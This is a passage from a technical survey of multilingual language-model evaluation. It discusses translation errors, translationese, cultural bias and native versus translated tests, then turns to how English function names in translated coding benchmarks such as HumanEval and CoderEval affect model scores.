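Thellmann and colleagues also predicted how the models would rank if the translations had no errors, and the ranking barely changed. This is weak evidence that translation errors don't affect rankings. Their formula gives an error the same weight for every model, and every model answered the same items, so it could hardly have produced a different ranking.

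Some translated items have faults other than mistranslation. In HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a text, 327 of the 10,042 items had empty answer options in at least one EU20 language. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) sampled 228 items from the Chinese part of MMMLU and found two that were entirely different questions from the English items with the same numbers.

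### Unnatural wording

A translation can keep the meaning but be awkward enough to make the item harder. One Latvian question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, and the answer is "blue". The machine translation gave the choices in the nominative case (*zils*), but the sentence requires the accusative, so the human editor changed *zils* to *zilu*.

Errors like this tend to appear when software translates the question and the choices separately. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) found them in the Ukrainian part of Global-MMLU and recommends giving the translating model the whole item at once. The researchers retranslated four tests into up to eight languages of eastern and southern Europe. Small open models scored higher on the new translations than on existing ones, by an average of 0.9 points on MMLU, 1.6 on HellaSwag, 2.4 on the science test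 ARC and 3.4 on Winogrande.

A translation can raise scores by giving away the answer, so a higher score does not prove that the translation is better. In Winogrande, the model must work out what a word refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy does not fit into the suitcase because it is too big." In Ukrainian, "too big" takes a masculine ending for the trophy and a feminine one for the suitcase, so a careless translation lets the model answer from grammar alone. Yukhymenko and colleagues removed such leaks, which should lower scores, and repaired the links between questions and answers, which should raise them, so the 3.4 points are the net result of both changes.

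### Traces of English

Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than text originally written in the language, and it keeps some patterns of the source language. Linguists call these features translationese, and machine translation researchers were the first to measure their effect on test scores.

Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, analyzed results from three years of a yearly competition between translation systems. About half of the input sentences in a typical test were already translations. A Chinese-to-English test, for example, contained Chinese sentences that a person had translated from English. Human raters gave the best systems higher marks on translated sentences than on original ones in all 17 translation directions. The gap for the best system was about 25 points on a 100-point scale in the 2017 English-to-Turkish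 test, but there was almost no gap in the 2018 Russian-to-English test. Some system rankings also changed depending on the kind of input.

Those systems had to translate the sentences, so the result does not show that translated exam questions are easier to answer. They might be, if a Chinese phrase follows its English source so closely that the model recognises the English behind it. Lin and colleagues split the effect of translation in two:

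$$S_{translated} - S_{natural} = C + E$$

Here $S_{natural}$ is the score on the same items in natural Chinese, C is the model's gain from English cues, and E, usually negative, is the effect of distorted meaning. Nobody has the items in natural Chinese, so Lin and colleagues tried several substitutes.

In one experiment, the Chinese items were translated back into English and given to three GPT models. The models scored 2.2 points lower than on the original English, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Without GPT-5.4-mini, which often returned no readable answer, the interval included zero. Any error in the back-translation also lowers the score, so the drop is weak evidence about cues.

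In a better test, DeepSeek's chat model rewrote 119 of the translated items in more natural Chinese, keeping the content and answers the same. Five models then scored 2.5 points higher on average, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. If English cues had been helping the models, removing them should have lowered the scores. The small rise fits better with the idea that unnatural wording had made the items harder.

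The gain was 10.3 points on "high-residue" items, while "low-residue" items lost 1.5 points. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that items with more English residue are more fragile, but much of the contrast may come from how they selected the items. They classed an item as high-residue if all three GPT models got it right in English and at least one got it wrong in Chinese. They did not select items by looking for English in the wording. Items chosen for a failure will tend to do better under almost any rewording, and items chosen because all three models succeeded can only do worse for those models.

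There is little sign that inherited English raises scores much in Chinese. It could matter more in a low-resource language, where recognising the English helps a model more. Thellmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Choenni and others, which found that machine-translated tests could overestimate models' performance, especially in low-resource languages.

### Questions that assume American or European knowledge

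The Columbus question is unfair to a Giriama speaker even when it is translated perfectly. The answer "blue" is correct only because an English nursery rhyme says Columbus "sailed the ocean blue".

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) measured how many MMLU questions require knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. About 200 annotators judged 2,850 questions, 50 from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. By majority judgement, 28% required such knowledge. The share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural labels. North America accounted for 64.5% of the regional labels and Europe for 20.4%.

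Global-MMLU therefore labels each item in this sample as culturally sensitive or culture-neutral, so that users can report the two scores separately. Singh and colleagues compared how 14 models ranked on each group with how they ranked on the whole sample. Averaged across languages, the models moved by a total of 7.3 places on the sensitive items, or about half a place per model, and 3.7 places on the neutral ones. The neutral ranking was bound to stay closer to the overall ranking, because neutral items make up 72% of the sample.

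Culturally sensitive and neutral items differ in subject as well as in culture. On the full sample, models scored higher on the sensitive items, probably because most of them come from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well. On a smaller version with 200 items of each kind, models scored lower on the sensitive items. A benchmark builder who wants to isolate the effect of culture should compare sensitive and neutral items within the same subject.

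Foreign content can also inflate a model's score. Models are trained on a great deal of text about American elections, so a Yoruba question about American elections may be easier for them than one about Nigerian elections, which a speaker in Lagos is more likely to ask about.

### What human editing changes

Singh and colleagues report that models' results differ notably between human-translated and machine-translated versions, and they consider human translation essential for low-resource languages. But 16 of the 41 translated languages in Global-MMLU have only machine translation, while 14 had professional translators or editors and 11 had volunteers. Professionals changed about 38% of the samples in the set they edited, while volunteers changed about 18%. Singh and colleagues attribute this difference to time and resources, so a lower edit rate does not mean that the machine translation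 was better.

The Latvian study directly compared raw and edited machine translations. A fluent speaker corrected output from a free translation service, and six models answered both versions. They averaged 83.6% in English, 71.3% on the raw Latvian and 74.3% on the edited Latvian, so editing removed about a quarter of the gap with English. The 3-point gain was not statistically significant, but with 112 questions each model's score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

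The six models ranked in the same order on both versions, which supports Etori and colleagues' suggestion that machine translation may be good enough for comparing models in a language like Latvian. The result is weaker evidence of how well any of the models handles Latvian. Editing can also make a much larger difference than it did here, as with the tool-use requests in *BenchMAX*.

In Giriama the models averaged 47.6%, and the best, o1-preview, reached 64.3%. Random guessing would give 25%. The models are probably much weaker in Giriama than in Latvian, but no second translator checked the items, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

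### What a 24-point gap can show

*MMLU-ProX* has the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages, each with up to ten answer choices. Xuan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate the items, critique its translations and revise them. A model from a different company then checked for remaining errors. In 15 languages, two professional translators rated 280 items for accuracy, fluency and completeness from 1 to 5. Average accuracy was 4.68 for French, 4.14 for Wolof and 4.06 for Yoruba. The law questions in Yoruba scored so low that Xuan and colleagues had to retranslate the whole subject.

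Xuan and colleagues report gaps of up to 24.3 points between high- and low-resource languages. This matches the difference between the best score in French and Indonesian (81.3%) and the best in Yoruba (57.0%), all achieved by DeepSeek-R1. That model scored 79.5% in English, 22.5 points above its Yoruba score. Other models have much larger gaps. For example, o4-mini falls from 73.7% in English to 24.1% in Wolof, a drop of almost 50 points.

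Sampling noise is well under a point with so many items, and every language has the same questions, so neither noise nor the choice of topics can explain the gaps. That leaves the models and the translations as possible causes. If every Yoruba item contained an error, and errors lowered scores by 11 points, the highest estimate from EU20, translation would explain about half of DeepSeek-R1's gap. It could explain more, because errors in Yoruba may well be more serious than those in EU20.

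Comparing models on the same translation gives a better estimate of how much faulty translation lowers scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.6% in Wolof, 21 points below its English score. It could hardly have scored that high if faulty translation had made more than about a quarter of the items unanswerable. Unanswerable items therefore explain less than half of o4-mini's 50-point drop. The rest must come from something that affects o4-mini more than DeepSeek-R1, such as weaker Wolof or more difficulty with clumsy wording. Answers that the scoring program can't read may also lower some scores. InternLM3 scored 0.6% in Wolof, far below what guessing would give, which suggests that it rarely produced a readable answer.

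The gap doesn't measure how well the models would handle questions that Yoruba speakers ask, because all the questions come from an English test. The translated items may also favor Claude models, since a model may interpret its own translations more easily. Etori and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

### Translated tests against natively written ones

A translated test may be good enough for choosing a model if it ranks models in the same order as a test written by speakers of the language. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Gold vs. Translation* for 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They compared DeepL translations of MMLU with native tests in seven pairings, including two from INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. At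 0.89, two tests rank about 94% of model pairs in the same order, and at 0.51 about 75%.

| Native test | Agreement with translated MMLU (τ) | Shared models in the top five | Does translated MMLU add information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 | Yes |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 | Yes |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 | Yes |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 | Yes |
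| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 3 | Marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.72 | 3 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3 | Not shown |

High agreement is expected in part because the models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and large models beat small ones on almost any test. To account for this, *Gold vs. Translation* first predicted each native score from the model's size and its result on Belebele, a reading test in the same language, and then added the translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved. A "yes" in the last column means that the improvement was statistically significant and remained so when any one family of models was left out.

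Translated MMLU worked best where the native test covered similar school and university subjects. It still worked for the Norwegian quiz, which is full of Norwegian culture and geography, so local content alone did not make it fail. It worked worst for the Swedish facts test, but that is also the only test without multiple-choice answers, so either its content or its format could be responsible. All five languages are European and DeepL was the only translator, so the result may not carry over to Amharic, where the translation would probably be worse.

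Whether test items are translated or native can change which model scores higher. Lin and colleagues gave six models the 228 MMMLU items translated into Chinese and 545 Chinese exam questions from INCLUDE. GPT-4o scored 78.4% on the translated items and 78.2% on the native ones, while Qwen-max, a model from a Chinese developer, scored 72.7% and 85.1%. GPT-4o therefore led by almost six points on the translated test, but Qwen-max led by about seven on the native one. Qwen-max may know more about what Chinese exams cover, but that knowledge is useful to Chinese users. Lin and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Wu and others, in which local people's judgements of models correlated at 0.47 with results on translated tests and 0.68 with results on native tests.

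### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Comparison with English | Validity in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Lowest | Item by item, if the meaning survives | Uncertain, and worst where translation systems are weak |
| Machine translation with human editing | Moderate | Item by item | Better wording, but the same foreign content |
| Professional translation | High | Item by item | Good wording if the translator knows the subject, but the same foreign content |
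| Localisation (names, units and references adapted) | High | Weaker, because an adapted item may be easier or harder | Better content, within the limits of the original test |
| Items first written in the language | Highest, unless exams already exist | None item by item | Best, if the writers know what local users need |

*MMLU-ProX* cost almost $80,000, including model testing, or about 24 cents per translated item. Machine translation with spot checks therefore seems to have become cheap. Checking every item by hand would cost far more.

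Translators need rules for localising test items. *EXAM2* (2026), a multilingual audio benchmark, allows them to replace a cultural reference as long as the intent of the question stays the same. A translator who changes feet to metres also has to change the numbers and the answer key, and should record the change so that users can leave the item out of comparisons with English.

INCLUDE avoids translation by using 197,243 questions from local exams in 44 languages, as Barth and Rehm describe. Native questions are also harder to answer from memorised English than translated ones, whose English originals may have been in the model's training data. A search found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions in *MSQA* (2026), a set of natively sourced factual questions.

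Native items can't reliably measure a model's performance gap between languages, since an Amharic exam may simply be harder than an English one. They still allow sound comparisons between models within Amharic. Where exam boards publish results, the builder can also compare each model with the people who sat the same exam. Another option is to translate the native items into English, which moves the risk of translation error to the language with the best translators. The translation may lose some local meaning, as may have happened in *CulturALL*.

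For a low-resource language, it is sensible to use a modest parallel set of carefully translated, mostly culture-neutral items and a separate set written originally in the language. The parallel set measures the gap between a model's performance in that language and in English, while the native set shows which model to choose. The two scores are best kept separate, since averaging them would hide both results.

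### Checking a translation

Before anyone translates, a subject teacher and a translator should draw up a list that gives an agreed word for each technical term and notes where none exists. Software can then look for inconsistent use of these terms. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of tool-using agents in Southeast Asian languages, checked repeated terms this way, compared outcomes in English and in translation, and had native speakers review samples. A simple program should also confirm that no field is empty and that the answer choices are still in their original order.

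Back-translation means translating an item back into English and comparing the result with the original. It finds gross errors well. Lin and colleagues flagged 15 of their 228 items for low word overlap, and both mismatched questions were among them. But a good back-translator, human or machine, tends to repair awkward wording, so the method misses much of what makes an item unnatural. For a language like Giriama, a person also has to do the back-translation, preferably one who has not seen the English.

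Two reviewers should then read the items separately, because each will miss some faults. GPT-4o passed all 119 rewritten Chinese items. Two human reviewers read a sample of 50, and one rejected four items while the other rejected one, which had lost a list of statements it depended on. If there is only enough money to check a sample, a larger one gives more assurance. If reviewers find no faults in 50 randomly chosen items, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 6%. If they find none in 300, it could be as high as about 1%.

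Finally, native speakers who know the subject should answer the items without seeing the key or the English. If several of them agree on an answer that differs from the key, the translation is the first thing to check. If they disagree among themselves, the item may be ambiguous, or it may use a term that people know only in English. They can also report items where the grammar reveals the answer. Checking only the items that strong models fail, as in the correction of MGSM, would miss these because the models answer them correctly.

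If nobody can fix an item in one language, benchmark builders should remove it from the comparison in every language, including English, so that all the scores cover the same questions.

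## Handling English function names in coding tasks

When people translate a coding benchmark, they usually translate each task's description but leave the function signature in English. Even a careful Hindi version then contains an English function name that roughly describes what the code should do.

### Why the signature stays in English

Here is a small Python item with a Hindi description:

```python
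# दी गई सूची से दोहराए गए मान हटाइए और बाकी मानों का क्रम बनाए रखिए।
def remove_duplicates(items):
```

The Hindi asks for a function that removes repeated values from a list and keeps the remaining values in order. The model writes the body. A program called a test harness then saves the model's code to a file, loads it and runs tests such as this one:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]
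```

The test calls a function named `remove_duplicates`. If a translator changes the name in the prompt to `दोहराव_हटाओ` ("remove repetition") and the model uses that name, Python can't find `remove_duplicates` and stops with an error, so the harness marks a correct solution wrong. Translating the parameter `items` is less risky, but it still breaks any test that passes the argument by name, as in `remove_duplicates(items=[3, 1, 3, 2])`.

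In a larger program, code other than the tests also uses the function's name. CoderEval takes its tasks from open-source projects, where other functions may call the one that the model writes, and that function may have to call others by their English names. Translating a name breaks these calls too, and in Java the project may not even compile. Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) therefore kept CoderEval's signatures in English when they translated its descriptions for *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*.

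A function's name only has to match the code that calls it. For a self-contained function like `remove_duplicates`, a benchmark builder can change the name in both the prompt and the tests. This is much more work in a project with hundreds of files.

### How an English name could bias the score

As with the earlier `count_even` example, a model could guess this task from the signature alone. If it writes `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, a common Python idiom that drops repeats and keeps the order, it passes. If it writes `list(set(items))`, it fails, because a Python set doesn't keep the order and only the Hindi sentence mentions order. How much a name helps therefore depends on how much the description adds to it.

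The English name could also make the item harder, because the model has to switch language and script between the description and the signature.

Researchers have measured how much models rely on names in code and how scores change when only the description changes language. The claims that English names inflate Hindi scores and that the change of script lowers them are inferences from such results. Measuring either effect would require changing the names while keeping the Hindi description the same, and none of the experiments below did this.

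### Five description languages with the same English signatures

Afrin and colleagues used 460 CoderEval tasks, half in Python and half in Java, with descriptions in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4 drafted the translations, and native speakers who work in software engineering corrected them, sometimes restoring English technical terms that sounded unnatural in translation. Each model received an English system prompt, the English function signature and the description, but none of the surrounding project. The three models, all from 2024, answered every prompt ten times, producing 69,000 pieces of code. The table shows the percentage that passed the tests.

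| Programming language and model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, GPT-4o mini | 23.35 | 30.00 | 22.35 | 24.09 | 23.91 |
| Python, DeepSeek-V3 | 26.87 | 30.00 | 25.96 | 24.13 | 25.30 |
| Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.13 | 31.04 | 25.26 | 24.48 | 25.17 |
| Java, GPT-4o mini | 32.78 | 31.20 | 33.61 | 32.26 | 33.39 |
| Java, DeepSeek-V3 | 26.35 | 26.83 | 25.70 | 26.83 | 28.43 |
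| Java, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.13 | 32.30 | 17.91 | 35.00 | 37.26 |

In Python, all three models did better with Chinese descriptions than with English ones. GPT-4o mini's pass rate rose the most, from 23.35% to 30.00%. Hindi descriptions made little difference except for Claude's Java code, where the pass rate fell from 37.13% to 17.91%.

Some of the smaller differences that Afrin and colleagues report as statistically significant are probably noise. They compared the outcomes of every run, but they set the models to be as predictable as possible, so ten runs of one task give nearly identical results. Counting 230 independent tasks instead of 2,300 runs gives GPT-4o mini's Chinese advantage a standard error of about 2.2 points. That advantage still looks real, but DeepSeek's 0.9-point loss with Hindi in Python does not.

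The Chinese advantage may not extend beyond these tasks. Afrin and colleagues repeated the experiment on ClassEval, a set of 100 Python classes. For each class, the model writes several connected functions at once. GPT-4o mini scored 36% with Chinese and 37% with English, DeepSeek scored 45% and 41%, and Claude scored 11.3% and 12.8%. None of these differences was significant, but with 100 classes the test could have missed a gain of a few points.

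Claude's poor result with Hindi in Java seems to be at least partly a problem with the form of the code. Only 33.91% of its Java code compiled when the description was in Hindi, compared with 49.04% in English. A model that misunderstood the Hindi would more likely write valid code for the wrong task. Bad translations can't be the main cause either, since GPT-4o mini did slightly better with the same Hindi descriptions than with the English ones. Reading a sample of the code that didn't compile would probably show what went wrong.

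The English signature was the same in all five conditions, so this experiment can't show how much it helped. A model that worked only from the signature would score the same in every language. GPT-4o mini's one-point gap between English and Hindi in Python could mean that it reads Hindi almost as well as English, or that it often doesn't need the Hindi description. It does use the descriptions to some extent, because switching to Chinese changed its results. In one task, which asked for all subclasses of a class, the Chinese description led to code that removed duplicates and passed, while the English one led to code that could return the same subclass twice and failed.

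#### The names that models choose

Native speakers among the researchers also inspected the code from the first run. Identifiers were almost always in English, whatever the language of the description, but the language of comments varied more. Given Hindi descriptions, Claude wrote comments in Python far more often in English than in Hindi (30.6% against 0.9%), but given Chinese descriptions, it used Chinese more often than English (17.6% against 11.9%).

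To see whether the English signature was causing the English identifiers, Afrin and colleagues ran a smaller test on 100 Python tasks in Italian. In one condition they translated the signature into Italian. In the other they left it in English and told the model to write comments and identifiers in Italian. (The published percentages are multiples of 1/50 in the first condition and 1/51 in the second, so each condition seems to have covered only about half of the tasks.)

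| Identifiers in the model's code | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Italian, with an Italian signature | 88% | 92% | 36% |
| Mixed, with an Italian signature | 10% | 8% | 58% |
| All Italian, with an English signature and an instruction to use Italian | 29% | 18% | 14% |
| Mixed, with an English signature and an instruction to use Italian | 41% | 53% | 73% |

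For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, an Italian signature was far more effective than an explicit request for Italian names. The test covered only word choice. Afrin and colleagues could not run the code against CoderEval's tests, which call the functions by their English names, so nobody knows whether the Italian signatures made the code more or less correct.

When given English signatures, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek sometimes translated the function name even though the prompt told them to restate the signature. In a scored test, such answers would fail even if the code were otherwise correct. Benchmark builders who ask for target-language identifiers but provide an English signature therefore risk introducing a new artefact that would lower scores only in languages other than English.

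### Python and Java allow names in other scripts

Afrin and colleagues used Italian because a Chinese or Hindi signature would have mixed scripts. They also say that programming languages don't support Chinese or Hindi characters in identifiers, but both programming languages they tested do.

According to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis*, a name can contain letters from outside the English alphabet and combining marks, which Devanagari needs for most of its vowels. `दोहराव_हटाओ` is therefore a valid function name, although keywords such as `def` and `return` have to stay in English. Python has allowed non-English letters in names since version 3.0. Von Löwis (2007) proposed the change in *PEP 3131*, pointing out that many people who write Python don't know English or even the Latin alphabet well. Oracle's *Lexical Structure* similarly allows Java names to contain letters and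 digits from all of Unicode, so that programmers can write names in their own languages.

Python and Java treat look-alike names differently. The Hindi word बड़ा ("big") contains the letter ड़, which a computer can store either as one character or as ड followed by a dot. Python converts both forms to the same one when it reads a name in code. Java treats them as different names, so a model could write a method name that looks right but doesn't match the test. Python does not convert ordinary strings, however, so a harness that looks up a function by a string has to convert the string itself.

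Function names in other scripts are legal but rare. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (2026) tracked open-source code from 2015 to 2025 and found that comments and text strings increasingly used other languages, while the names of functions, classes and variables stayed overwhelmingly English. The study's language detector works poorly on short text, so the exact shares for names are uncertain. One obstacle is that programmers who write in Arabic or Chinese must keep switching keyboard layouts. An English signature is therefore realistic for a Hindi-speaking programmer on an international project, and models have probably seen few functions with names like `दोहराव_हटाओ`.

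### How much models rely on names

The best evidence that names matter comes from experiments that rename functions and variables in English code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) took problems from HumanEval, a widely used Python benchmark, removed the descriptions, and asked models to complete each solution from its signature and first lines. They then replaced the names with neutral ones such as `func0` and `var0`, or with misleading ones from an unrelated program, without changing what the code did. The table shows the percentage of completions that passed the tests.

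| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Neutral names lowered scores by at most about four points, and DeepSeek's score rose. Misleading names lowered scores by 11 to 29 points. In one example, the existing code had begun to calculate how far numbers lie from their mean. After the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 Turbo continued the code by counting odd and even numbers.

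GPT-4o mini solved 88% of these problems without seeing a description in any language. It was also given the first lines of the solution, which a normal prompt doesn't include, so the figure overstates how much a signature alone helps. But a coding test can clearly contain a lot of help outside the description.

The function name seems to matter most. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues replaced a single name and asked for a summary of the code. The summaries' average score for overlap with a reference text was 16.8 when they replaced the function name, 18.5 when they replaced a parameter, and 19.0 when they replaced a local variable, even though the function name appeared only about once per piece of code and parameters appeared about three times. Warning the models that the names might have changed somewhat reduced the loss from misleading names but did not remove it, so telling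 a model to ignore the function name is unlikely to solve the problem in a Hindi test.

Names had a much smaller effect when the rest of the code determined the answer. When the researchers renamed a variable whose type was clear from nearby code, models' scores on identifying that type changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points. This suggests that an English function name would help most where a model understands the description poorly, as it might in Amharic or Yoruba. If so, English names would hide the largest weaknesses, those in low-resource languages, but nobody has tested this.

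Names can also help a model remember code it saw in training. *When Names Disappear* (2025) asked models to predict the output of code, a task in which names should make no difference. Hiding the names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.6% to 70.2%, possibly because the names had helped it recall memorised code. *AdaptEval* (2026), a benchmark in which models adapt existing code, used renaming to check for such memorisation. Its models lost up to 7.36% when every identifier changed, which *AdaptEval* takes as a sign that few of its items had leaked into training data. By another measure, 41% of HumanEval's items showed signs of leakage for GPT-3.5. A model given a Hindi version of an old English benchmark may therefore recognise a problem from its function name and recall the solution.

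### Remedies and what else they change

Builders can replace the English name in several ways, but each changes the test in some other respect too.

| Remedy | What the prompt contains | What changes besides the language |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | `def f1(a):` | English loses the help of a descriptive name too, and recalling memorised code becomes harder |
| Native-script names with an adapter | `def दोहराव_हटाओ(सूची):` | The name is of a kind that models have rarely seen, and the model has to copy it exactly |
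| Romanised names with an adapter | `def dohrav_hatao(suchi):` | The spelling is not standard, and the model has to connect it with the Hindi in Devanagari |
| Input and output only | "Read the numbers from one line and print the result" | The program also has to read and print its data in the right format |

#### Neutral names

Neutral names are the simplest choice for self-contained functions. The builder makes the same replacement in the prompts and tests for every language, so all versions have equally uninformative signatures. Parameters need neutral names too, since a name like `items` suggests a list.

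*Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used this method for 945 coding questions from Stack Overflow in English, Spanish, Japanese and Russian. Each function name contained only the number of the original post, as in `f_3844801`. The paper also tested an early OpenAI coding model with the name `function` for every task and with names made from the first few words of each description. In English, the model passed 47.2% of the time with post numbers, 43.1% with `function` and 43.2% with the descriptive names. In Russian, the figures were 51.9%, 48.1% and 48.3%.

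Descriptive names were no better than `function`, presumably because they only repeated information from the description. English names can still bias results in a Hindi item, where the name repeats the task in a language that the model may know better. Two neutral names also differed by four points, so a builder should choose one and use it throughout. A post number may not be entirely neutral, because it identifies a web page that the model could have seen in training.

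Changing the function names is not enough if the prompt includes worked examples. When Wang and colleagues added one test to the prompt, the model's pass rate rose from 47.2% to 63.4% in English and from 51.9% to 65.0% in Russian. A line like `remove_duplicates([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]` reveals much of the task in any language, even if the function is renamed `f1`. For a test of Hindi understanding, it is better to leave such examples out of the prompt or to report results with and without them.

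#### Native-script and romanised names

A Hindi name gives the Hindi item the same kind of help that the English name gives the English item. An adapter, a small piece of code between the model's solution and the tests, lets the original tests run unchanged. In Python it can be one line:

```python
from solution import दोहराव_हटाओ as remove_duplicates
```

If the tests pass arguments by name, the adapter has to translate the parameter names as well. In Java, the adapter can be an extra method with the English name that calls the one with the Hindi name. In a large project, the adapter handles calls to the new function, but the model still has to use the English names of everything else.

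Wang and colleagues tested this idea early on with descriptive names. They took the words from the description, in the language it was written in, so the Russian names were apparently in Cyrillic. The model did about as well with these names as with `function`, but that is weak evidence about Hindi or Amharic, since Russian has far more training text than Amharic.

A model may do worse with Devanagari function names even if it interprets the description correctly, because it is unfamiliar with such names or miscopies a vowel sign. If each solution defines only one function, the harness can avoid the copying problem by accepting that function under any name.

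Romanised names avoid the change of script inside the code and are easy to type on an English keyboard. But Hindi speakers spell romanised words differently, so one reader may expect `dohrav` and another `dohraav`. The model also has to read romanised Hindi, which is a separate skill from reading Devanagari. Romanised names make sense if the intended users write code that way. Neutral names are better for isolating the effect of the English name.

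#### Input and output only

A builder can also drop the signature and test a complete program. In the example, the harness would give the program the line `3 1 3 2` and expect `3 1 2`. The model can choose any names, and no English name appears in the prompt. But the program can now fail because it prints the list with brackets or commas, and somebody has to translate the format rules accurately. This method also doesn't suit tasks like CoderEval's, where the model has to write one part of an existing project.

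### Measuring the effect of the name

A simple first check is to delete the description and give the model only the signature. If it passes, it could have solved the Hindi item without reading any Hindi. The builder can run several models this way and report separately on the items that none of them solved. Those items will tend to be harder, so the comparison with English must use the same items.

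A fuller test combines two description languages with two kinds of name. Let $S(L, n)$ be the score with a description in language L and names of kind n, either English or neutral. The amount by which English names narrow the gap is then

$$B_L = [S(en, neutral) - S(L, neutral)] - [S(en, English) - S(L, English)]$$

Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 74% in Hindi with English names, and 77% and 62% with neutral ones. The gap grows from 6 to 15 points, so $B_L$ is 9 points. If neutral names lower both scores equally, for example by making memorised code harder to recall, that loss cancels out. A negative $B_L$ would mean that English names widened the gap, perhaps because the change of script made the Hindi items harder.

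HumanEval's 164 problems are rather few for comparing two language gaps. If 12% of outcomes differ between the two languages, about the rate in GPT-4o mini's Chinese comparison, each gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The difference between two such gaps has a standard error of about 3.8 points if their errors are independent, so an effect smaller than seven or eight points could easily be noise. Detecting a smaller effect requires more tasks, because repeating the same 164 would add little.

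The choice between English and neutral function names, like the choice of instruction language, depends on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. English signatures make sense for testing a product that helps Hindi-speaking programmers with existing English code, but if the goal is to measure how well a model understands Hindi descriptions, neutral names are a better fit.

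## Writing coding tasks in other languages

Most multilingual coding tests translate their problems from English, and replacing the English function names doesn't change that. A translation can lose a detail that the program depends on. A model may also have seen the original problem and its solution in training, which could help it more in some languages than in others.

### Translations of HumanEval

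One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns all the prefixes of a string, from shortest to longest. The prompt contains the function name `all_prefixes`, a description of the task inside the code (the docstring), and an example in which `'abc'` produces `['a', 'ab', 'abc']`. The early multilingual versions of HumanEval translated only the descriptions.

*HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) covers 23 languages, including English, and 12 programming languages. GPT-4 translated each problem and then translated it back into English. A program compared the result with the original using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Peng and colleagues dropped any problem that did not score above 0.95 after a few attempts, which left 80 problems, about half of HumanEval.

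GPT-4's Python scores on those 80 problems hardly varied between languages. It averaged 78.5% in the languages with the most data, such as Spanish and Arabic, and 77.6% in the group with the least, which included Greek, Turkish and Afrikaans. The filter may partly explain this, because it kept only problems that GPT-4 itself could translate in both directions. None of the 23 languages has as little data as Yoruba or Amharic.

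*mHumanEval* (Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri, 2024) extended the approach to 204 languages and kept all 164 problems. Three translation systems produced up to 13 versions of each docstring, and a program chose the one with the best automatic quality score. One of the two quality measures didn't work for about half of the languages, so the choice for those languages depended on back-translation alone.

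Native speakers who could program also translated the problems into 15 of the languages. Their translations scored almost the same as the machine translations on automatic measures, and Raihan and colleagues conclude that the two are similar in quality. This is weak evidence, because they had already used the same measures to pick the best machine translations. Ten of the 15 languages also belong to the two best-resourced classes.

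On average across the 204 languages, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 solved about 74% of the Python problems, GPT-3.5 solved 36%, and WizardCoder, a model specialised in code, solved 10%. In one failure, GPT-3.5 answered a request in Nyanja, a language of Malawi and Zambia, with code that used the Nyanja word `sindikiza` in place of `print`. All six models scored 8.8 to 9.0 points lower in Java than in Python, although their Python scores ranged from 10% to 74%. Models of such different ability are unlikely to all lose nearly the same amount, so the Java figures may contain an error.

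Both benchmarks kept the English function names, and neither tested how much the models needed the translated text. The programs also process the same English data in every translated version, so solving the Nyanja version does not show that a model can write code that processes Nyanja text.

Besides function completion, BenchMAX includes 713 harder problems from programming contests, taken from a collection called LiveCodeBench. Nine of its 17 languages, including Telugu, Bengali and Thai, use a non-Latin script, but it doesn't cover Hindi or Amharic. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 83.2% on function completion and 60.4% on the contest problems.

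Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to draft the translations because Google Translate tends to translate function names as well as descriptions. Native speakers then corrected the drafts. The table shows how the translation method changed the average function-completion score.

| Model | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini | Corrected by native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
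| Qwen2.5 72B | 50.4% | 75.5% | 78.6% |

Raw output from Google Translate lowered the scores by 22 and 28 points, while output from GPT-4o-mini lowered them by 1.5 and 3.1. Most of the larger drop therefore probably came from changes to the code rather than from clumsy wording. Benchmark builders can detect such changes with a program that compares everything outside the task description with the original.

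### Official and translated problem statements

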